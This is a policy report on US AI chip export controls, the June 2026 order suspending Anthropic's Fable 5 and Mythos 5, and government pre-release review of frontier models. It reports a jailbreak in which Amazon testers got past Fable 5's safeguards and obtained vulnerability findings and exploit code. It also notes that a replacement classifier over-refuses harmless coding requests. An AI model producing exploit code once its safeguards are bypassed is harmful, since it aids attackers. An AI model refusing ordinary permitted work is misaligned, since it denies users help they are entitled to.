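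Export law deals mostly with goods that cross a border, and it was unclear whether it covered using a chip over the internet. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to settle the question. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains the bill. Without it, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on November 19, 2026, that regulates what happens to chips after they are sold. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know the chips will go into a data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power.

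The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million. About 570 chips at the January rule's performance ceiling would reach it, far fewer than a frontier training run needs, so this rule leaves little room for serious training on rented chips. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also adds license requirements for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies' own operations there.

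The rule came out just before Trump was due to meet Xi again, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026), so trade talks do not always lead to looser controls. It also revealed a dispute within the administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted "to the bitter end." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Commerce of blocking action for months.

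Nvidia was in no position to object, because Huang had just resigned as chief executive over a scandal that included his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The board brought him back 11 days later. On November 17 Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. She did not say why, or whether sales might resume.

### How far China has fallen behind

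The largest estimates of China's disadvantage come from people who want tighter controls. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee, as Anthropic's head of national security, that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese-made ones, and that their makers produced perhaps a hundred times as many. He cited testimony by Commerce Department officials for both figures. The figures compare what each side's chip designers can supply, but Chinese developers have never had to rely only on chips made in China.

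Smuggling has supplied some of the rest. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip takes one and a half to two kilowatts including its share of the cooling, a rough rule of thumb, this would be 750,000 to a million chips. Training a frontier model may take 100,000. The smuggled chips are presumably scattered among many owners, but smuggling on this scale would still seriously weaken the controls.

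Huang long denied that Nvidia's chips were being smuggled. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of Nvidia's systems weighs nearly two tonnes. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) quotes both statements and argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips ended up. The law hasn't put much pressure on Nvidia to find out either, because an exporter's liability depends partly on what it knew about the buyer. Nvidia now says it will make companies that rent out its chips verify their users' identities and locations, according to *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026).

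Chinese AI models are closer to their American rivals than Chinese chips are. Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Part of that lag might exist without the controls, since American companies started ahead and spend more. On the other hand, the lag doesn't show all the damage from the controls, because Chinese developers have made up for scarce chips by finding cheaper training methods, renting computing power abroad and, Chhabra says, training their models to mimic American ones.

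Complaints from people in China about the chip shortage are some evidence that the controls hurt. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that the heads of Chinese AI companies openly blame the embargo for holding them back, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). Both Amodei and the executives have an interest in making this claim. The controls have most likely kept Chinese development some months behind where it would otherwise be, but nobody can say with confidence how many.

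### Did the controls help China's chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made in China using a 7-nanometer process, which is finer than the controls were supposed to allow. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection by the market researcher TrendForce that domestic suppliers would reach 50 percent of China's AI chip market in 2026.

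That share partly reflects the controls. Blocking most foreign chips raises the local share of those that remain, even if the total is much smaller than it would have been. China had already set out to build a complete chip industry in 2014, eight years before the AI chip rules. The controls probably sped this up by giving Chinese chipmakers customers who used to prefer Nvidia. Rhodium Group, a research firm, said of the October 2023 rules that American policymakers were "placing a big bet" that time was on their side.

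So the controls could slow China for several years but make it harder to slow afterward. The outcome depends heavily on chipmaking equipment. Chhabra says China struggles to make 7-nanometer chips in large numbers without extreme ultraviolet machines. But in February 2026, when two House committee chairmen called for tighter limits on chipmaking tools, Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026) reported that China appeared to be making breakthroughs that Washington had long tried to block.

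### Computing power or market share

American officials and executives mostly agree that the United States should beat China, but they disagree about what winning means. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, told a conference that he measures success by market share, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. On that view, the United States gains when a Chinese company buys Nvidia's chips, because the company stays dependent on American technology and sends no money to Huawei. Huang has made the same case for years. He said in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

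Chhabra thinks access to chips and the tools to make them is the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. He asked the Senate to keep the H200 chip out of China, close the gaps in equipment controls and stop Chinese companies from using American chips or frontier models remotely. Trump announced H200 sales to China later that month. Amodei compared the sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea."

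Both sides have money at stake, because Nvidia wants customers and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips. The argument depends on whether China would stay dependent on American chips if Americans kept selling them. Chhabra expects the Chinese government to accept them only until its own are good enough. The government's behavior supports him, since its regulators raised security concerns about the H20 as soon as Washington approved its sale. Market share in China is a poor goal if the government is determined to switch suppliers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that, in the meantime, H200 sales give China more high-end chips than it would otherwise have and improve its ability to develop frontier models.

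### Slowing a rival is different from slowing the race

None of these people proposed to slow American AI. Chhabra wanted to "maintain and extend" the American lead, and Krishnan wanted American companies to sell more. The controls restrain Chinese developers but don't limit the size of the models American developers can train.

The controls may even help American developers move faster. AI chips are scarce, so Nvidia can usually sell the chips it cannot sell in China to other buyers, often American ones. The January 2026 rule gave American buyers legal priority by requiring sellers to certify that exports would not delay American orders. The controls therefore largely shift computing power from Chinese developers to American ones without reducing the total. Five big technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency expected investment to rise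 a further 75 percent in 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

Slowing China could still help slow the race if a bigger lead made the United States more willing to slow down, though this is disputed. So far the government has tried to extend its lead. The controls show that it can restrict chips, the main input to AI development, under existing law, and that it will sometimes accept billions of dollars in lost sales to do so. But this power depends on the chips going abroad, and export law gives the bureau no comparable power over how many chips an American company installs in a data center at home.

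## The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to bar Anthropic, an American developer, from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a license. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so it took both models offline for everyone, and the public could not use Fable 5 again until July 1. The order is evidence against the claim that governments never act against frontier AI. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

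### Three days on the market

Anthropic released both models on June 9. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organizations that defend important software, through a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for help with cyberattacks and other dangerous work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said Anthropic had told the government about the release date several times and nobody objected.

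Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then discovered a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") while testing the model. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the jailbreak. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies called senior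 officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios.

On June 12 officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes, without describing the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that imposed the license requirement and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

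Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. They eventually accepted less, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also rejects harmless coding requests more often.

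On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter allowing certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, and to provide staff and computing power for testing them.

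### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. David Sacks, a White House adviser and former "AI czar," gave the fullest public explanation a day later. He said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak that could turn the public model into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks said the administration had acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the order once Anthropic patched the jailbreak. Another source told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously.

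An official gave a somewhat different reason in Axios' *Scoop* (2026): the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. That would justify a delay even if Anthropic fixed the jailbreak immediately. Of the reasons officials gave, this one comes closest to deliberate pacing, though it concerns release rather than development.

Officials had also lost some trust in Anthropic before the launch. In the spring, the government had approved a list of 111 organizations that would get access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut that company off when the government asked. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, say the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before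 Fable 5 came out. A group linked to China had also reportedly used the jailbreak already, but *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the evidence for this was unclear and that Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call." He said the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, according to S&P Global (2026). The National Security Agency's earlier worries fit that account. But Jassy's call probably made some difference, since officials had let the June 9 release go ahead and then acted about a day after hearing from him.

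Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed no capability unique to Mythos-class models. It gave the same tasks to other models, and at least eight, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. The law firm Steptoe reported at the time that a group of security leaders had urged the administration to lift the controls.

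This is good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because a technique tried only on easy problems might also work on harder ones. Anthropic says it reviewed this possibility with the government and Amazon and found no such danger, but most outsiders cannot check its claim.

Anthropic's broader objection was that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, the company argued, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. Anthropic still said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts."

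Amodei had made the same argument two days before the order. He called for mandatory outside testing for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. So the company and the administration mainly disagreed about how much evidence the government needs and what procedure it should follow.

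### Was the order retaliation?

Many people suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already suing over its designation as a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion two days after the order, when he posted that the Pentagon had expelled the company "forever" and that "every passing day proves why that was the right move" (Fortune, 2026). Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness about national security.

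Critics also asked why the order covered only one company's models. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, objected that the US and British governments had both reviewed Fable 5 before its launch. The administration then disabled the model within a day of another company's complaint.

Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and much of the evidence supports him. The complaint came from one of Anthropic's biggest investors. The administration had been working with Anthropic on Mythos for months, and the order lasted only 18 days, while the Pentagon is still defending its designation in court. Officials told Axios they singled out Anthropic because no other company's model had matched Mythos, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is the best at this kind of hacking. On June 26 OpenAI also limited the release of its new GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

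Still, OpenAI got a request, while Anthropic got an order with 90 minutes' warning. Sacks says this was because Anthropic refused to cooperate, but Anthropic disputes how much it was told. The security worry was probably real, but months of hostility likely made the officials quicker to assume the worst. Rasser thinks the government needs a better process, because in June the fate of a major product depended on which technology company the officials believed.

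### Whether answering a prompt is an export

To justify the order, the Commerce Department needs an argument along these lines:

1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
2. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are technology that the department can control.
3. Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country.
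4. A foreign national who uses the models over the internet receives a release of that technology.

Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, which the bureau had also used against Nvidia in 2022. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters usually concern sales to particular buyers, often in China. Lutnick's letter covered every foreign person worldwide except US lawful permanent residents and a few protected groups. Yet one of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds that the models' reported capabilities give some factual basis for concern about those agencies, but calls the letter's worldwide reach unprecedented.

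It is also unclear whether a model is "technology" under the act, which defines the term as information necessary to develop, produce or use something else. Lutnick did not say what that something was. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled model weights, which fit the definition better. Mayer Brown believes the order was the first time the department had treated a model itself as controlled technology.

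The claim that using a model releases it to the user is the weakest part of the argument. A user who types a question gets only an answer, while the weights, which would let someone run the model anywhere, stay on the company's servers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, cites the bureau's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology alone is not a release. The bureau had also said in three advisory opinions, the latest from 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January, would be largely unnecessary if export law already covered such use.

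The government would probably point to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. A rival could copy some of a model's abilities this way without seeing the weights, and Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign companies of doing so. The Harvard essay compares this to software, where the deemed-export rule leaves out the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Distillation also takes so many questions that it's a poor reason to cut off a single employee or a small business.

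Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests another theory, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack. This avoids the question of whether the weights have gone anywhere, because the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, so the government would have to show that only a complete ban could keep the dangerous answers from foreigners. That depends on how well Anthropic's safeguards work, which the two sides already disagreed about.

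The exemption for published software also gives Anthropic a plausible defense, according to the Harvard essay. The defense is stronger if the government is right that everyone who uses Fable 5 receives the technology, because Anthropic would then have already given it to the public on June 9.

Rozenshtein considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face, and more so than the one behind the Pentagon's supply chain designation. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground." Rozenshtein also doubts that remote use counts as an export, so their views are closer than they sound. According to the Harvard essay, the emergency economic powers law would have been an even weaker basis, because it exempts "informational materials" and the most relevant emergency order concerns imports. Export law offered a more regular method. Mayer Brown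 says the bureau could have published a temporary control on all models above some technical threshold, which would at least have let other developers know whether their models were covered.

### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order. Its development team includes Canadians working from Canada. The company called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential," according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It argued that the department had exceeded its legal authority, and it planned to ask for an injunction while the case continued.

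Legion's lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and negotiated instead. So no court ruled on whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, and the government can still use that theory. A short ban can be hard to challenge in court, even if its legal basis is weak, because it may end before a court rules.

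Members of Congress asked many of the same questions. On June 18 two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a list of twelve, which Representative Liccardo's office published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether other available models had the same capability, what Anthropic had to do to get its models back, and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires before it controls an emerging technology. A month later Kessler told the House committee that there had been no interagency review and that an "is informed" letter did not need one.

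In August five Democratic senators also wrote to the administration. In the letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they accept that the security concerns may have been real but call the process ad hoc and unpredictable, and they ask for a framework in law. Both groups wanted to protect the American lead, and neither asked in its letter for slower AI development. The senators worried that sudden bans would drive customers to Chinese models.

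### How seldom anyone stops an AI system

In *The Law of Stop*, the Israeli law professor Oren Perez (2026) uses the June order as his opening example of a stop without a dedicated legal regime behind it. He had two language models from different companies independently classify some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where someone could have stopped it, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own.

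The 80 percent includes cases in which no one could have stopped the system, so it does not measure how often someone should have. Most of the incidents also have little to do with frontier development. Perez's survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam is more relevant. Only seven of the instruments contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when the system may start again.

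Aviation has a more developed system. The US regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes and before investigators had established the cause. In November 2020 it allowed each aircraft to fly again once specified repairs had been made. Perez sees something similar in the staged return of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because access returned only after Anthropic had trained the new classifier. But while airlines could read the conditions for the 737 MAX, Anthropic and the administration negotiated the conditions for the models in private, and the House members were still asking what they were six days after the order.

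### What the order slowed

The order restricted access to two finished models, but Anthropic could still train new models of any size with all the chips it had. The order was therefore not the pause in development that AI safety experts had been calling for, although Albergotti (2026) wrote in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, on the night of the order, that this "pause" "may finally have happened."

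Users lost the most. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and Anthropic says it had deployed the model to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, so most of them had to use a weaker model for less than three weeks. Security teams lost a tool that helped them find flaws before attackers could. The British government's AI Security Institute was still testing the models when it lost access.

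The order affected research mainly through Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom use the company's models in their work. Rozenshtein warned that it might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak, and that a lasting rule would make it very hard for American companies to hire foreign talent. That could slow development substantially. But the June 26 letter let the foreign staff use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, and there is no public estimate of how much work they lost. Anthropic also had to assign people to the new classifier, and some of them might otherwise have helped with new models.

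Taking the models offline may even have freed some computing power for training, since serving a popular model takes a lot of chips. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, writes that Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscriptions because of worries about capacity. When the company reversed that plan in July, he wondered whether it would have to cut back on training. The same reasoning suggests that the order gave Anthropic spare chips for a couple of weeks, though nothing public shows what it did with them.

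The lost income is also unlikely to have delayed the next model. Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion, and 18 days without its two newest models was a small loss by comparison. A ban lasting many months would have been much more serious, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Anthropic's later releases show no obvious delay. Anthropic's *Newsroom* listed a new model, Claude Sonnet 5, alongside the announcement of Fable 5's return. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 (*Claude Fable 5.2*). Outsiders don't know Anthropic's original schedule, so a delay of a few weeks could have gone unnoticed.

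Rivals probably gained a little. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the general public around July 9, when Fable 5 had been available for only about 11 of the previous 30 days. Willison thinks competition from GPT-5.6 was the main reason Anthropic had to keep Fable 5 in its subscriptions. The senators' letter also says that a Chinese AI company's share price roughly doubled after the order, which is a sign of what investors expected but doesn't show that many customers switched. European politicians took the shutdown as a reason to build their own AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. If European governments act on this, the order could add competitors to the race.

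The threat of another order may matter more than the 18 days. An official told Axios that any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration before release, and another person called the result a "de-facto licensing regime." Kessler told the House committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models." A developer that believes him has good reason to show the government its next model before releasing it, even though no law requires this and no court has approved the tool.

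## Government review of models before release

No American law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Yet in June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to hold back its newest model, GPT-5.6, and the public had to wait 13 days for it. The request worked partly because OpenAI was already sharing its models with government testers. The Commerce Department had forced two of Anthropic's models offline two weeks earlier, which probably also helped.

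### The testing agreements

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind. The institute was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, study their abilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements. NIST described this as a research collaboration and mentioned no power to delay a release.

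The Trump administration kept the agreements and in 2025 turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On May 5, 2026, the center signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The center had also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Trump's AI plan.

By then the White House was becoming more cautious. In April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), news outlets reported a day before the May agreements that the administration was considering government clearance of new models.

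### Executive Order 14409

On May 21, Trump was due to sign an order on government review of AI models, but the White House postponed the ceremony over worries about American competitiveness, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

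*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs several agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic spying, then decides whether a model is good enough at hacking to be a "covered frontier model," after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and others. The ability to automate AI research or help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify a model, because only hacking ability counts.

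A developer can ask whether its unfinished model is likely to qualify. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before it shares the model with "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Under the order, the window ends when the partners get the model, so the public could wait longer. News reports often describe the window instead as 30 days before public release.

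All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as their authority for a licensing system, but they can still use other laws, and section 5 preserves the powers that agencies already have. Axios and a White House official have treated the clause as a ban on licensing, which is broader than what it says. The license requirement that the Commerce Department imposed on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 ten days after the order went against the order's spirit but didn't violate its wording.

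The order also does not specify what happens if officials conclude from a test that a model is dangerous. The developer could learn of that conclusion and still release the model without violating the order.

### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing its new model to the administration since before the order against Anthropic. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had spoken to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the day before. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part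 of the government had tested and approved the model.

A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's own tests support the comparison. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, roughly matched an earlier Mythos model on a test of exploiting software flaws while producing about a third as much text. Sol also found bugs in two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own.

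OpenAI opened the limited preview on June 26 and told the government which partners were taking part. It said this kind of process should not "become the long-term default," because it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company said it was going along because this looked like the best route to a broad release within weeks.

The same post gives OpenAI's own safety reasons for releasing the model in stages, but the government's request explains most of the delay, and perhaps all of it. Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day.

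The Center for AI Standards and Innovation did further testing, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light." OpenAI released all three versions to the public on July 9. A White House official rejected the phrase "green light" and said, "No such permission is required or granted."

The official was right about the law, since Executive Order 14409 gave nobody the power to halt a release, as Perez points out. Perez attributes the government's leverage to the voluntary testing agreements. Those agreements explain how officials knew what GPT-5.6 could do, but the recent order against Anthropic better explains why OpenAI gave up a launch it wanted.

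### The unpublished framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to write a voluntary framework of detailed procedures for reviewing models. They finished on time. On August 4 the White House went through the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, but it did not publish it.

Most of what outsiders know comes from Axios, which spoke to people briefed on the White House meetings. They say the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several agencies take part in each review, and the model has to stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, not early versions.

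Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt. This is a strange gap in a security policy, because nobody can recall published weights, whereas Anthropic withdrew two closed models within hours in June.

There is a reasonable case for some of the secrecy, because developers could tune their models to stay just below the threshold if the hacking test were public. Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, has warned that developers might "game" such tests. But the June order classifies only the test and the threshold, not the framework. Asked about this, an official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

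Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, called the decision to keep the framework secret "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Critics also warn that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start, which is a concern for smaller developers (Nolan 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent in edits (Gioino 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*). By September a coalition from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), but it was still secret in mid-October.

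The list of models the government has reviewed is also incomplete. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names four that it had worked on by early August:

| Model | What the government did | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Imposed an export license requirement three days after release | Offline for 18 days |
| Mythos 5 | Imposed the same requirement | Offline for two weeks, then back for selected partners |
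| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview | Public release 13 days late |
| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Got access before release | No reported delay |

GPT-5.6 is the only one of the four that the government is known to have held back before its public launch. None of these cases ended in a permanent block. All of them came before the framework was finished, so they are a poor guide to how long reviews take under it.

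### Is this licensing?

Many observers think the government now effectively licenses frontier models. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, reached that view in June. Until then it had been unclear whether officials were singling out Anthropic or starting an industry-wide policy, and the request to OpenAI convinced him it was the latter. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already called the order against Anthropic the worst kind of licensing, because officials acted after the release and without agreed standards.

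In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) also calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. He notes that outsiders still don't know which models it covers or whether companies may share them with foreign governments. Conner works at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, which published his fullest argument, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes there that no single step created a licensing system, but says officials now set a standard for new models, help choose who gets them early and influence when the public can have them. He thinks that after what happened to Anthropic, a company can't treat a request from these officials as optional.

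Conner is mostly right about the few companies that build the strongest closed models. OpenAI accepted the government's terms within days even though it disliked them. His argument is weaker for the rest of the industry, since the framework exempts open models and probably won't reach companies with less advanced models. If a developer refused the terms, the government might issue another export order, but no court has decided whether such an order is legal.

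In one way the informal system is worse for developers than a licensing law, which would normally give them published criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. Conner also worries about favoritism, such as an administration giving one political party early access before an election and denying it to the other. There's no evidence of anything like this, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the framework is secret. He wants Congress to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. Some members of Congress have gone further and proposed making approval mandatory.

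### What a 30-day review would cost

Suppose a developer releases a new model every 90 days, and a review delays each release by 30 days. The developer still releases about four models a year, because every launch moves back by the same amount. But for 30 of every 90 days, its customers use a model that it would otherwise have replaced.

The same calculation, the delay divided by the time between releases, works for other cases. The last column below assumes that a developer uses the full 30-day window and then runs a partner preview as long as GPT-5.6's.

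| Time between releases | 13-day delay | 30-day delay | 43-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 22% | 50% | 72% |
| 90 days | 14% | 33% | 48% |
| 180 days | 7% | 17% | 24% |

If each new model earned $100 million a month more than its predecessor would have, a 30-day delay would cost the developer about $100 million per release, or $400 million a year with four releases. The loss could be much larger if a rival launched a better model during the delay and took customers.

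The added delay could also be smaller, because a government review could run alongside the developer's own testing. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before the preview. A 30-day review that overlapped with work like that for 20 days would add only ten days. The request for nearly finished models makes overlap harder, because a developer has usually done much of its testing by then.

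### Why the next training run can go ahead

A review before release delays the release of a finished model. It doesn't have to delay the next training run, because the chips, data and researchers that run needs don't have to wait for the release. A developer can start the new run the day the old one ends, and can keep using the unreleased model in-house during the review.

A delay could still slow development indirectly. The developer loses some income, hears less from users and may have to send engineers to Washington. Investors might also value AI companies less, which would make it harder for those companies to pay for chips. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist, called the new restrictions "hugely bearish" in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. But a delay of two to four weeks is unlikely to do much to slow a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars.

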